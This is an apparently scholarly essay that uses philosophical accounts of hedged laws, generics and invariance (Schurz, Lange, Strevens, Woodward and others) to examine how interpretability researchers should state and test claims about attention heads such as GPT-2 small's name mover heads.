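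The researcher can avoid this by reporting two rates, 0 out of 80 with quoted speech and 900 out of 920 without. Readers can then work out the rate for their own mix of prompts. This calculation assumes that the head does as well on their interviews as on the researcher's prompts of the same type, which they would have to check.

### Other things equal and other things right

Scientists often protect a general claim with the phrase "ceteris paribus", Latin for "other things being equal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished two hedges covered by this phrase in 2002. A comparative hedge requires other factors to stay the same. For example, "Other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to have an accident" compares two situations that differ only in blood alcohol and its effects. An exclusive hedge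 requires disturbing factors to be absent. "Other things being equal, planets have elliptical orbits" is exclusive because a strong pull from another star would make the orbit non-elliptical even if the pull never varied. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has suggested "other things being right" as a better name for the exclusive kind.

Schurz (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws*, distinguishes claims about other things being equal from claims about other things being right. Let *z* stand for all the background conditions that a claim doesn't mention. In the first kind of claim, more of one thing gives more of the other at every value of *z*, as long as *z* stays fixed. The second kind of claim requires only that the relation hold for some values of *z*. It is much weaker and much harder to refute, because a failure at one value of *z* doesn't rule out the others.

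The comparative claim about the name mover head is that the more attention it pays to a name, the more it raises that name's logit. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.81 between the two across 500 samples. This supports the claim but doesn't test it directly, because the sentences also differed in many other ways. A researcher could test it directly by running one prompt twice, changing only the head's attention and letting everything that depends on it change too. This keeps the unknown factors exactly the same. In most sciences the nearest equivalent is a randomized experiment, which balances those factors between two groups, apart from chance differences.

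Even so, the relation may hold against some backgrounds and not others. Schurz proved that a comparative claim holds against every background only when the causes do not interact, in a sense he defines precisely. The parts of a transformer do interact, since the outputs of later heads depend on what earlier heads wrote, and a normalization step rescales the residual stream before the network computes its logits. A realistic claim about a head's effect on the final answer will therefore include both hedges: more attention raises the logit if the rest is held fixed and certain disturbances are absent.

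The 900 successes in the invented example are consistent with the comparative claim being either true or false. On prompts with quoted speech, the head might attend to the wrong name and copy it. The comparative claim could then hold on all 1,000 prompts, including the 80 failures, because the head would still raise whichever name it attended to. Or the head might attend to the right name and write nothing useful, and the claim would fail on those prompts. The researcher can find out which happens by looking at the attention and then changing it, but not by counting correct answers.

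Keil doubts that "other things being equal" belongs in general claims. He argues that the phrase gets its content from a particular situation, much as "here" and "now" do, and therefore fits statements about single cases. By that standard, it makes sense to say, "On this prompt, with everything else as it is, more attention to Mary would have raised the logit for 'Mary'." Many interventions on networks support a statement of this form, but researchers have to argue separately that the effect holds on other prompts.

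Schurz also divides exclusive hedges into definite and indefinite ones. A definite hedge names the disturbing factors. "Except in quoted speech" is definite, and it covers 80 of the 100 failures. An indefinite hedge, such as "if nothing interferes", excludes disturbing factors without naming them. The usual example of a claim that needs an indefinite hedge is "birds can fly". A bird may have a broken wing or oil on its feathers, or belong to a species that never flies, and no list of such exceptions would be complete.

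Unlike a bird, a network is a fixed function that accepts prompts only up to a certain length, so a complete list of the prompts on which the head fails exists in principle. But nobody could write the list down, and a reader would learn little from it. The researcher has no short description that fits the 20 patternless failures and no successes. Until someone finds one, only an indefinite hedge will cover those failures, and critics suspect that such a hedge makes a claim empty, because a researcher could use it to excuse any failure after the fact. It is safer to combine a definite hedge with a frequency, as in "except in quoted speech, the head copies the unrepeated name on about 98% of prompts like these". This claim is true and leaves out very little of what the researcher knows.

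### Birds fly

Researchers usually write sentences like "name mover heads copy names". Linguists call these generics, general statements that don't specify how many cases they cover. Generics are common throughout science. Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, cites a study that found at least one generic in 89% of a sample of psychology articles, counting only titles, highlights and abstracts. Claveau and Girard, in *Generic Generalizations in Science*, argue that many supposed ceteris paribus laws are generics and that philosophers came to treat them as laws by historical accident.

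A sentence about what one attention head does is, strictly speaking, a habitual, like "Mary smokes after work". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that many linguists analyse habituals and generics alike, with an unspoken operator, Gen, where "always" or "usually" could go. Applied to the head, this analysis gives "Gen, for occasions on which the prompt has an unrepeated name, the head copies it".

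It is very hard to say when a generic sentence is true. "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "ducks are female" is false, although only female ducks lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true even though fewer than 1% of them do, while "books are paperbacks" is false even though more than 80% of them are. So a 90% success rate doesn't guarantee that the generic sentence about the attention head is true, and a much lower rate wouldn't necessarily make it false.

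For the linguist Ariel Cohen, the truth of many generics depends on probability. "Tigers are striped" is true because a randomly chosen tiger is more likely than not to have stripes. The probability must also exceed one half within every salient subgroup, which explains why "bees are sterile" sounds false even though most bees are sterile workers, since queens are fertile. If quoted speech counts as a salient subgroup, Cohen's rule makes the generic about the head false, because the success rate there is zero. Before anyone noticed what the 80 failures had in common, the rule would have made the same sentence true. But experiments suggest that people do not follow this rule, since adults readily accept generics about a property found in only one salient subgroup.

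The philosopher Bernhard Nickel ties generics to mechanisms instead. According to Lemeire's summary, he holds that "ravens are black" is true if a mechanism of the relevant kind makes at least some ravens black. This account seems to suit mechanistic interpretability. It would make the generic about the head true if the 900 successes come from a mechanism of the sort researchers are looking for. Lemeire objects that the account makes generics too easy to satisfy. Psychologists who write "infants distinguish between leaders and bullies" would be wrong if only a handful of infants did so, even through a genuine psychological mechanism. Similarly, if the head copied the right name on only 30 prompts out of 1,000, few readers would accept the generic about it, however well a researcher had traced the mechanism on those 30.

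Lemeire proposes that a scientific generic attributes to a category one of the properties that make it scientifically useful, and that each discipline has its own standard of usefulness. "Name mover heads copy names" would then be true if copying names is part of what makes "name mover head" a useful category for interpretability. That is plausible for the three name movers in GPT-2 small. The proposal also explains why the label "backup name mover head" is less satisfactory, since the heads it covers behave in several different ways.

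Lemeire also shows that a generic may report an average. The paper "Americans overestimate social class mobility" compared the average estimate with the true figure and did not count how many people guess too high. Readers of interpretability papers can also mistake an average for a count. For instance, "the circuit reproduces the model's preference for the indirect object" summarizes an average logit difference, not the number of sentences where the circuit does this.

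### Normally

A claim can also allow for exceptions by covering only normal cases. "The head normally copies the unrepeated name" supports a default inference. A researcher who knows only that a prompt contains an unrepeated name may conclude that the head will copy it. If the researcher then learns that the prompt contains quoted speech, they withdraw the conclusion but keep the general claim. New information never cancels a valid conclusion in ordinary deductive logic, so philosophers have developed special logics for default inferences.

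Schurz and Wolfgang Spohn, another philosopher of science, disagree about what "normally" means. For Schurz, "*A*s are normally *B*s" implies that most *A*s are *B*s, so we can test it with ordinary statistics. The claim about the head passes this test on the original prompts, where the rate is 90%, but narrowly fails on prompts with 50% quoted speech.

Schurz (2001), in *What is 'Normal'?*, argues that evolution connects the normal with the frequent. Living things must keep themselves in certain states to survive. If most birds of a flying species could not fly, the species would not have lasted. He therefore expects claims about what is normal in biology, psychology and the social sciences to be reliable as well as common, and he extends the argument to cultural evolution.

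It is unclear whether the argument also applies to trained networks. Training resembles selection in that it keeps what works and changes what doesn't, but it optimizes the accuracy of the whole network on its training data. It could therefore explain why a head usually does something useful on text like that data, but it gives no reason to expect the same success on sentences from a researcher's templates. It also doesn't guarantee that the label names the useful thing the head does, as the copy suppression example shows.

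Spohn defines the normal by what someone expects, as roughly "the not unexpected". He ranks possible situations: 0 for those that contain nothing exceptional, 1 for exceptions, 2 for exceptions to the exceptions, and so on. A law holds normally if it is true in every situation of rank 0. His example is Hooke's law, which relates the force on a spring to how far the spring stretches. The law holds for properly made springs handled with the usual care, but fails for springs that are overstretched or made from uneven material, and nobody could have listed all such conditions at the start.

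On this account, the 80 failures don't count against the claim once the researcher regards quoted speech as a special case. The 20 patternless failures are harder to judge because nothing about those prompts is unusual. A researcher who would still be surprised by a failure on the next ordinary prompt ranks such failures above 0 and can keep holding the claim, but not if they have come to expect occasional failures. Two people with the same data may therefore disagree about whether the head normally copies the name, and on Spohn's account both can be right by their own expectations. This makes the account a good description of how people reason with exceptions, but a poor basis for a published claim unless the researcher also says which conditions count as normal.

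### What the head could do

John Stuart Mill rejected the idea that laws have exceptions. In 1836 he wrote that a balloon is no exception to the law of falling bodies, because the law is that heavy bodies tend to fall, and the balloon has this tendency even while the air holds it up. On this reading, a claim about what an attention head does describes a capacity, which other parts of the network can mask. The claim needs no hedge, since the head may have the capacity on every prompt, including those where the head fails to produce the expected behavior.

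Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, gives the most careful defence. He proposes that a law of this kind is true if systems of the relevant type have the disposition the law ascribes to them, and the disposition shows itself fully when the system is on its own. One of his examples is a carbon monoxide molecule, which rotates and vibrates at once. Physicists work out how something that only rotated would behave and how something that only vibrated would behave, then combine the two by a law of composition. Neither behaviour appears by itself in the molecule, but physicists need both to explain the energies they measure.

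Hüttemann uses the law of composition to answer an objection from Earman and Roberts, who asked how a tendency can explain what actually happens when other tendencies may overwhelm it. He replies that the law determines how much each tendency contributes. He doubts that such strict laws exist outside fundamental physics, but he thinks rougher local rules would do. A transformer has part of such a rule built in. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate what a name mover contributes directly to the logit for "Mary", though the final rescaling complicates the calculation. Its indirect effects follow no equally simple rule, because they depend on how later heads respond to its output.

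A different objection, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is that specifying when the capacity shows itself brings the hedge back. If it shows itself "when nothing interferes", little has changed. Hüttemann therefore specifies that no other factors are present at all, interfering or not. This works well for a molecule or a planet, but it is less clear what it means for an attention head, which depends on the rest of the network for its input.

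Wang and colleagues came close to such a test when they measured copying. They took the network's internal state at a name, multiplied it by the weights that determine what the head writes, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The name movers' high scores are good evidence that they can copy names, but not that they can copy the *unrepeated* name specifically, because the simulation fixed which name the head attended to. In the running network, the S-inhibition heads influence which name the head attends to. On the capacity reading, the original sentence therefore attributes to one head what several heads do together.

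Backup name mover heads show why someone might still want this reading. They copy the unrepeated name mainly when the name movers are missing, so "these heads copy the unrepeated name" would be false as a claim about what they usually do. But anyone who used a description of their usual behavior to predict the effect of deleting the name movers would get the prediction badly wrong.

A capacity claim must still be refutable. Hüttemann compares Newton's first law, that bodies move uniformly in a straight line unless forces act on them, with a made-up rival under which they rotate unless forces act on them. No one ever observes a body free of all forces, but physicists can still test the two laws by weakening the force and seeing which behaviour the body approaches. As a magnetic field grows weaker, a charged object moves more nearly in a straight line and does not begin to rotate.

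The researcher in the invented example could do the same with the 80 prompts that contain quoted speech. Suppose another head responds to quotation marks and disturbs the name mover. If the name mover comes closer to copying the right name as the researcher scales down that head's output, it had the capacity and the other head was masking it. If the name mover still fails after the researcher scales down every influence that looks relevant, the claim that it has the capacity on those prompts becomes doubtful. The researcher can't yet run this test on the 20 patternless failures without knowing which influence to scale down.

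## Does "other things being equal" make a claim empty?

Because 20 of the failures have no pattern, the researcher cannot list the exceptions and can say only that the head copies the unrepeated name if nothing interferes. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1980s about whether a sentence like this asserts anything. Much of the argument concerns a dilemma that Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, drew from the work of the philosopher Carl Hempel.

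### False or trivial

One of Lange's examples is thermal expansion. When the temperature of a metal bar of length *L*₀ changes by Δ*T*, its length changes by

Δ*L* = *k* × *L*₀ × Δ*T*

where *k* is a constant for the metal. But a heated bar may stay the same length because someone is hammering on its ends, so the law as it stands is false. Adding "provided nobody hammers on the bar" excludes too little, since a rigid casing could also hold the bar in place. It also excludes too much, since gentle hammering makes no difference. Lange sees no end to such corrections. "Provided nothing interferes" would cover them all at once. But if interference is simply whatever keeps the bar from expanding by the right amount, the law now means that the bar expands by the right amount unless it doesn't, and no observation could conflict with that.

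The same dilemma applies to the claim about the attention head. It is false on 100 of the 1,000 prompts if it has no hedge, but an unlimited hedge would have let the researcher keep it even if it had failed on all 1,000.

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, object that Hempel had a different problem in mind. To predict a planet's path from Newton's law of gravitation, an astronomer has to assume that no friction, magnetism or other force besides gravity affects it. Hempel called such an assumption a proviso. The astronomer needs it to apply the theory, but the laws can be true without it. Because Newton's second law concerns the total force on a body, the proviso can be stated briefly and completely as the assumption that the total force on the planet equals the gravitational force. Hempel was interested in the fact that nobody can state this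 proviso without using the theory's own term "force".

Claims about networks can carry harmless provisos of this kind too. An attention head's weights and input determine exactly what it adds to the residual stream. Anyone who predicts the model's answer from that head alone assumes that the other parts make no difference, and they can state that assumption explicitly. Lange's dilemma concerns claims such as "the head copies the unrepeated name", which are false without a hedge.

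### Filling in the missing conditions

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, tried to defend hedged laws by treating them as incomplete. For example, psychologists and ordinary people rely on the generalization that someone who wants a thing and knows how to get it will try to get it. This has exceptions, such as a person who wants a beer but has a stroke on the way to the fridge. Psychology has no term for the burst blood vessel, but neurology does, and Fodor saw no reason to doubt that some more basic science could supply whatever condition was missing.

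The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Fodor's proposal. On any one occasion, wanting a beer consists in a particular brain state, which Fodor calls its realizer. A completer is a further condition that, together with the realizer, guarantees that the person tries to get the beer. Neither may guarantee it alone, because otherwise the trying itself would count as the completer, and every law would have one. In the simplest version of the proposal, a hedged law is true if every realizer has a completer.

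Stephen Schiffer objected that wanting a beer can consist in very different brain states, some of which probably have no completer. Fodor agreed and relaxed the condition so that a realizer could lack a completer for one law if it had completers for many other laws about the same mental state. Mott pointed out that the relaxed condition allows "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt". The brain states that realize thirst have completers for many good laws about thirst, so they meet the condition even if none of them ever leads anyone to eat salt.

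As a repair, Silverberg suggested requiring that sufficiently many realizers also have completers for the law itself. Earman and Roberts think this deals with the salt example, but they share Silverberg's worry that "sufficiently many" is as vague as the phrase it was supposed to explain. Keil's more basic complaint is that requiring some completer to exist is much easier than specifying it.

### A reason for every exception

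In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed to explain exceptions one at a time, after they occur. They compared a hedge to a cheque. Whoever asserts a hedged law promises to explain each exception by some factor independent of the law, and if they can't do so, the cheque was no good. In Earman and Roberts's reconstruction, "other things being equal, *A*s are *B*s" is true and not empty if it meets three conditions:

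1. *A* and *B* are properties of a kind that can appear in laws.
2. Every *A* either is a *B* or fails to be one for an independent reason.
3. There is at least one actual case, which may be either a *B* that the law helps to explain or an exception with an independent reason.

A reason for an exception is independent if it also explains something else that neither follows logically from the exception nor results from it. Hammering on the bar qualifies because it also explains the dents, but a spirit whose only effect is to stop bars from expanding does not.

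Earman and Roberts reply with a counterexample, the claim that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A glass marble doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and the same structure explains how it responds to heat. Every other sphere that fails to conduct has an explanation of this sort, so the absurd law meets the account's conditions, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. The account doesn't require the two properties to be related. Earman and Roberts see no way to add this requirement without assuming that we already know what makes one property relevant to another. They suspect that our grasp of relevance depends on our grasp of laws, and perhaps of hedged laws, in which case the account would be circular.

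Schurz proved a more general result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that Pietroski and Rey's version of "other things being equal, *A*s are *B*s" amounts to saying that for each *A*, there is some condition *C* such that either all *A*s that meet *C* are *B*s or none are. This requires only that something always settles whether an *A* is a *B*. The claim "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" is therefore acceptable on accounts of this type, since there is always some cause when she doesn't see one. Because the requirement is the same for *B* and not-*B*, the claim that she will *not* see a kangaroo must also be acceptable.

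Schurz calls such claims almost empty, rather than empty, because they imply that every outcome has a deterministic cause. That is false for outcomes that involve real chance, such as radioactive decay. The account is therefore too strict in those areas, although it still doesn't require relevance.

### The same test on a network

None of these arguments was about neural networks, but they carry over, and chance no longer limits them. In the invented example, suppose that all 1,000 prompts contain a comma, that none contains the word "Tuesday", and that the head always copies the word it attends to most. Now consider an absurd claim: other things being equal, if a prompt contains a comma, the head raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other word. The head never does this. By Pietroski and Rey's standard, there is still an argument that the claim is true:

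1. For a given prompt, the network's weights determine everything the head does.
2. So each of the 1,000 failures has an explanation in the weights and activations, which researchers can inspect.
3. These explanations are independent, because the same facts explain other things the network does.
4. A hedged claim is true, and not empty, if all its exceptions have independent explanations and it meets the two remaining conditions.
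5. The claim about "Tuesday" meets the two remaining conditions.
6. Therefore the claim about "Tuesday" is true.

It is hard to dispute that, for a given input, the weights determine the logits, apart from small rounding differences. When a chatbot answers the same question differently on different days, it is usually because its software picks each word at random, using probabilities the network has computed.

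Independence is also easy to establish. On a typical prompt, the head raised "Mary" and not "Tuesday" because it attended to "Mary". This attention also helps explain why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", a preference that is neither implied nor caused by the head's failure to raise "Tuesday". A researcher can check the explanation by moving the head's attention to another word and rerunning the prompt.

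It is more doubtful that whatever determines an outcome also explains it. A printout of every multiplication would determine the head's output, but nobody would learn much from reading it. Pietroski and Rey take explanation for granted, so they could require explanations that a person can follow. But the absurd claim meets this stricter standard more easily than the sensible one. "The prompt contained no 'Tuesday' to copy" is a short explanation that covers all 1,000 failures. When the head fails to copy the unrepeated name on the 20 patternless prompts, the best explanation available is that it attended to some other word, and nobody knows why it did.

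The two remaining conditions do not help much. Containing a comma is as legitimate a property of a prompt as containing an unrepeated name. Earman and Roberts think the first condition may also exclude properties that refer to a particular object, and a claim about one head in one network arguably refers to one. But this would exclude everything Wang and colleagues discovered about GPT-2 small, along with the claim about "Tuesday". If "this head" instead means the corresponding head in any copy of the same weights, the condition excludes neither.

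One case is enough to meet the third condition, and that case can be a failure with an independent explanation. A stricter version might require the law itself to explain at least one success. The claim about "Tuesday" would not meet this version because it has no successes. But suppose the claim were about a different word, and the head did raise that word the most on one prompt. The claim would explain that success only if the comma had something to do with it, so the stricter version assumes the notion of relevance that the account was missing. Pietroski and Rey were also willing to drop the third condition.

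A biologist who promises to explain every exception to a claim takes a risk, because there may be no explanation to find. The same promise about a neural network is empty, because the network can be inspected completely and some cause can always be found. For example, Zhang and colleagues traced many of GPT-2 small's errors with indirect objects to the object word. A defender of the three-step algorithm could call the object word an interfering factor and keep the algorithm, while a critic could say that the algorithm leaves out something the model uses. Knowing what causes the errors does not decide between these two descriptions.

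Relevance is easier to test in a network than in most sciences. A researcher can delete the comma, run the prompt again and see whether "Tuesday" becomes less likely. Woodward (2000) argues that a generalization is explanatory because it is invariant under interventions, not because it is a law, and he allows it to have exceptions. A test of relevance would rule out the comma, but it would not settle which failures of a sensible claim "other things being equal" excuses.

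### Disturbing factors and excuses

In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), Lange argues that a hedge can be meaningful without a complete list of exceptions. His example is that only aristocrats became commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown unusual gallantry as an ordinary sailor, or something like that. The last phrase leaves the list open, but it is easy to imagine what would refute the claim and what would explain away an apparent exception. Lange says people must be able to justify calling a factor disturbing without first checking whether the generalization failed.

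He develops the point with the chemical law that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace some of its aluminium atoms at random. Polyoxyethylene is another because it is a chain molecule of no fixed length. A chemist who understands these two cases can argue that olivine is like ruby and that nylon is like polyoxyethylene. DNA is like both, since its length varies and some of its subunits can replace others. But the hedge doesn't cover every source of variation. An element's isotopes differ in mass, which also makes the proportions vary, and chemists do not count this as a disturbance of the relevant kind.

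Lange contrasts this with a man who says, "I can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal." When he fails, he explains that he didn't mean on a muddy track, and he restates his claim to say that he can do it except on a muddy track, or with an injured leg, or something like that. He fails again, in good health on a dry track, and blames the date, the third Sunday in March. The date does not resemble mud or an injury, and by this point his hedge has no definite meaning.

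Earman and Roberts fear that a scientific community could behave like the runner, quietly changing what it counts as interference as new results come in. They mention astrologers, who explain failed predictions by saying that only a trained practitioner knows when the stars' influence holds. Lange replies that explicit wording doesn't guarantee honesty either. Chemists who had limited their law to compounds other than "network solids and polymers" could still have agreed, wrongly, that DNA was a polymer in the original sense. Lange is right that no wording can prevent this, but outsiders can more easily catch a community stretching a written exception than an unwritten one.

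His test separates the failures in the invented example. Anyone can see quotation marks in a prompt before running it, so quoted speech can count as a disturbing factor. A researcher who says that "something interfered" on the 20 patternless prompts is in the runner's position. Cases from real networks are harder to judge. If deleting a name mover head has little effect, researchers can point to backup heads, which they know about from other experiments. A second "Mary" in the sentence is much less clearly a disturbance, since people often repeat names in ordinary writing.

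Lange also allows scientists to ignore factors that arise too rarely, or have too small an effect, to matter for the purpose at hand. The scientists who discovered Boyle's law, that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant at a given temperature, did not know that the size of the molecules and the forces between them cause small deviations. Their law was still reliable at fairly low pressures and high temperatures for anyone who could tolerate some inaccuracy. Similarly, economists need not list a comet that destroys all life as an exception to the relation between supply and price.

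By this standard, 20 failures in 920 prompts may be negligible to someone who wants to know what the head usually does, but not to someone who needs it to work every time. Lange accepts the consequence that "other things being equal, *A*s are *B*s" can be a law even if some *A*s are not *B*s when no disturbing factor is present. The hedged law has content because it is reliable enough for a purpose, which it can be without being strictly true.

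### The conditions a mechanism needs

Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, offers a way to keep strict truth. He thinks that scientists who put forward a causal generalization usually have one particular mechanism in mind, even if they know little about how it works. He calls this the target mechanism, *M*. "Other things being equal, *F*s are *G*s" then means:

When conditions *O* hold, *F* brings about *G* by way of mechanism *M*.

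*O* includes everything the mechanism needs to succeed, which means that its enabling conditions are present and nothing interferes with it or undoes its effect.

Suppose biologists who believe ravens are black find a population of grey ravens and conclude that they were wrong. Decades later, someone discovers that a pollutant had stopped the birds' normal colour from developing. Strevens thinks the biologists would then say that the grey ravens had never been relevant to their hypothesis, any more than ravens that someone had bleached white. They had meant the ravens' natural colouring mechanism all along. Their hypothesis therefore contained a condition, the absence of this pollutant, that they could not have spelled out when they proposed it. Strevens calls such conditions opaque.

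A claim hedged in this way can still be false, because the target mechanism may not do what the claim attributes to it. Ravens, for example, might have turned out to be naturally grey, with a disease turning the familiar ones black. Strevens's best example is the economist A. W. Phillips's hypothesis that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. One mechanism does work as the hypothesis requires, provided that people's expectations about inflation remain constant. But the hypothesis was about the mechanisms that actually drove Western economies after the war, and it is false even with the hedge because expectations in those economies changed easily.

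This account also explains what is wrong with the claims about spheres and commas, since no mechanism leads from being spherical to conducting electricity, or from a comma to "Tuesday". Strevens regards a claim without a target mechanism as defective rather than false. He compares it to Victorian theories about the effects of "hysteria", a diagnosis doctors gave to women whose symptoms had many unrelated causes.

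A researcher can pick out a mechanism without understanding it. In the early twentieth century, Henrietta Leavitt found a relation between the brightness of certain variable stars and the length of their cycles. Nobody knew why the stars varied, but her hypothesis could apply to any star that varied for the same reason as the ones she had studied. Similarly, the researcher in the invented example could point to the 900 successes and say, "I mean whatever makes the head copy the name in these cases."

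This works only if one mechanism produces all or nearly all of those cases, which is not certain. "Diabetes causes high blood sugar" covers two mechanisms, a failure to produce insulin and a failure to respond to it. Rai and colleagues' single circuit for addition and box prompts was similar. Strevens thinks a claim about two related mechanisms can still be useful while research continues, though it doesn't mean quite what its users think.

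It can also be hard to tell whether two prompts involve the same mechanism. For Strevens, two events have the same mechanism if they have the same causal explanation, leaving out irrelevant details. Nainani and colleagues' circuit for prompts with a second "Mary" has the same heads as the original but a few extra connections. If this is the original mechanism, the three-step algorithm describes it wrongly, and the hedge can't save the claim, as it couldn't help Phillips. If it is a different mechanism, those prompts fall outside the claim, like a star that varies for some other reason. To decide, researchers would have to know which connections matter to the explanation, which is what they are trying to find out. So on Strevens's account, a hedged claim about a network has definite content, but researchers making it may not know which results would refute it.

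### Naming the exceptions before the test

Earman and Roberts regard hedged laws as unfinished work. On their view, scientists who state such a law have noticed that something mostly holds in a vaguely defined range of cases, and they suspect that an exact generalization is close by. In a later paper, Earman and colleagues suggest that "ceteris paribus" in scientific writing points to more respectable claims.

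One respectable kind of claim is a statistical one about a stated population. Earman and Roberts give the example of a study that related farmers' political activity between 1948 and 1970 to their economic position, while controlling for other factors such as whether there were progressive urban parties nearby. They argue that such a result can be tested, and can help explain particular events, without being a law.

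They also accept what they call near-laws, which have exceptions but are at least approximately true in almost all the cases they are meant to cover. Such a claim is definite only if "almost all" has an exact meaning. It has one for the second law of thermodynamics because statistical mechanics shows how extremely improbable a visible violation is. An interpretability researcher can give it an exact meaning more simply, by specifying the set of prompts and how to sample from it.

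In the invented example, the researcher could write down, before running any new prompts, that the head will fail on quoted speech and succeed on about 98% of the rest. For 500 new prompts of each type, the prediction is 0 successes with quoted speech and about 489 without, and chance would seldom change the second figure by more than about ten. If the head succeeds on only 410 of the prompts without quoted speech, the prediction was wrong. Each of the 90 failures will have a cause in the weights, but citing those causes would not make the prediction right, because the researcher did not name them beforehand.

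The researcher may then look through the 90 failures and find, say, that most of the prompts contained a list. "Except in quoted speech and lists" would be a reasonable new claim, but it would have to be tested on fresh prompts, since the researcher worded it to fit the old ones. Researchers can sometimes name an exception before seeing any failures. For example, knowing about feature absorption may lead them to expect a "starts with S" feature not to activate on some words that have their own features. A claim of this kind doesn't have to explain the 20 patternless failures, because the 98% already allows for them.

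## Can a generalization with exceptions still explain?

"Except in quoted speech, the head copies the unrepeated name on about 98% of prompts" is definite and testable, but that doesn't make it an explanation. A falling barometer also predicts storms with few exceptions without explaining them, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses the barometer to argue that whether a generalization explains depends little on whether it is a law or has exceptions. It explains if it would continue to hold when someone changed the things it relates. Fixing the barometer's needle at a random reading has no effect on storms, so the relation breaks down. But when someone heats a gas in a rigid container, the pressure rises as the gas law predicts. We can therefore use the gas law to work out what the pressure would have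 been at other temperatures, and for Woodward this is what makes it explanatory.

### What counts as an intervention

It matters how someone changes the reading. Lowering the air pressure would move the needle too, but it would also bring storms, and the barometer would wrongly appear to cause them. Woodward therefore sets conditions. Let *X* be the thing changed, *Y* the thing it supposedly affects, and *I* the process that changes *X*. *I* is an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* if:

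1. *I* changes the value of *X*, and the change is due entirely to *I*.
2. According to the generalization under test, this change in *X* should change *Y*.
3. *I* affects *Y* only through *X*, if at all. It leaves *Y*'s other causes alone, apart from those on the path from *I* through *X* to *Y*. The same goes for anything that causes *I*.
4. *I* is not correlated with *Y*'s other causes, with the same exception.

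In a drug trial, *X* is the treatment and *Y* is recovery. The trial violates condition 4 if the healthier patients get the drug. It violates condition 3 if patients recover because learning that they are getting the drug makes them hopeful. If the drug cures patients by killing bacteria, this violates neither condition, because the bacteria are on the path from *X* to *Y*.

The same conditions separate good experiments on networks from bad ones. Setting a head's output to zero violates condition 3 if it also removes a constant that later layers depend on. Replacing it with the head's output from a run with a different name comes much closer to intervening on the name alone.

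A generalization is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions. Holding under changes in other things isn't enough, since almost any true statement does. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would remain true if Mars were somewhere else, but it isn't invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. A generalization also fails to explain an outcome if changing the factor it cites would make no difference to that outcome. "Men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant" doesn't explain why a man isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking them.

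For the attention head, the claim has to relate a change in which name is unrepeated to a change in which name the head raises. A researcher can test this by editing a prompt so that "John" occurs once and "Mary" twice. If the head switches from "Mary" to "John", and makes the corresponding switch across the 900 prompts where it originally succeeded, the generalization is invariant over those changes and helps explain what the head did on those prompts. The 80 failures with quoted speech limit the explanation's range but don't invalidate it.

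### Scope and invariance

A generalization can hold everywhere without being invariant. One of Woodward's examples is that all regions of the universe one metre in radius contain background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This generalization doesn't relate one change to another, so we can't use it to work out what would make the temperature different.

The opposite case is Hooke's law for one particular spring, which pulls back with a force

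*F* = −*kX*

when someone stretches it by a length *X*. The constant *k* describes this type of spring, and there might be only one such spring in the universe. Even so, someone can stretch it by many different amounts, and the force will change as the equation predicts. The equation therefore explains why the spring pulls as hard as it does. Finding a million more springs like it would not improve the explanation. And the equation explains the force despite the exceptions to Hooke's law, such as overstretched springs.

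This favors the findings of Wang and colleagues, which concern a single network, over a pattern that researchers find in every model they examine but have never tested by changing anything.

Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's speed on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the gas pedal. The result explains the car's speed, but not very deeply, because it would fail on a hill, in a headwind or after a change to the engine. The engineering principles behind the car hold under all these changes and more, so they explain more deeply. Two generalizations are easy to compare when the changes one survives include all those the other survives. Otherwise, the comparison depends on which changes matter in the field. Economists don't much mind if their generalizations about how people choose would fail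 after brain surgery, but they do mind if they would fail when prices change. Similarly, a claim about how a model handles names should hold when there is a second "Mary", and this matters more than whether it holds for random strings of letters.

### Does the range belong in the claim?

One objection is that if a generalization holds only under some conditions, we should state those conditions. "*G* holds under conditions *D*, with exceptions elsewhere" seems to be a roundabout way of stating the strict law "whenever conditions *D* hold, *G* holds". On this view, the strict law is the explanation, and anyone who cannot state *D* does not have an explanation yet.

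Woodward replies that adding the range doesn't improve the explanation. Physicists use general relativity to explain why the sun bends starlight, and they expect the theory to fail at distances below the Planck length, which is far smaller than any particle. Adding "above the Planck length" to the equations would remove the exceptions, but it wouldn't explain what happens below that length. Only a new theory covering both scales could do that.

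He also argues that people can know that a case lies within the range without knowing where the range ends. Nineteenth-century physicists explained electrical phenomena with Maxwell's equations without knowing that quantum effects limit where the equations apply. Biologists rely on Mendel's rule that each of an organism's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering a given sperm or egg cell, and they discover the exceptions one at a time, such as a gene variant in house mice that causes taillessness. The known limits are often vague, so writing them into a law would make an exact law vague.

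This reply works well for explaining a model's past behavior, because a researcher can intervene on the prompt that produced it. It helps less with predicting behavior on untested prompts, since it may be unclear whether they fall within the range where the generalization holds. It also doesn't stop a researcher from narrowing that range after every failure.

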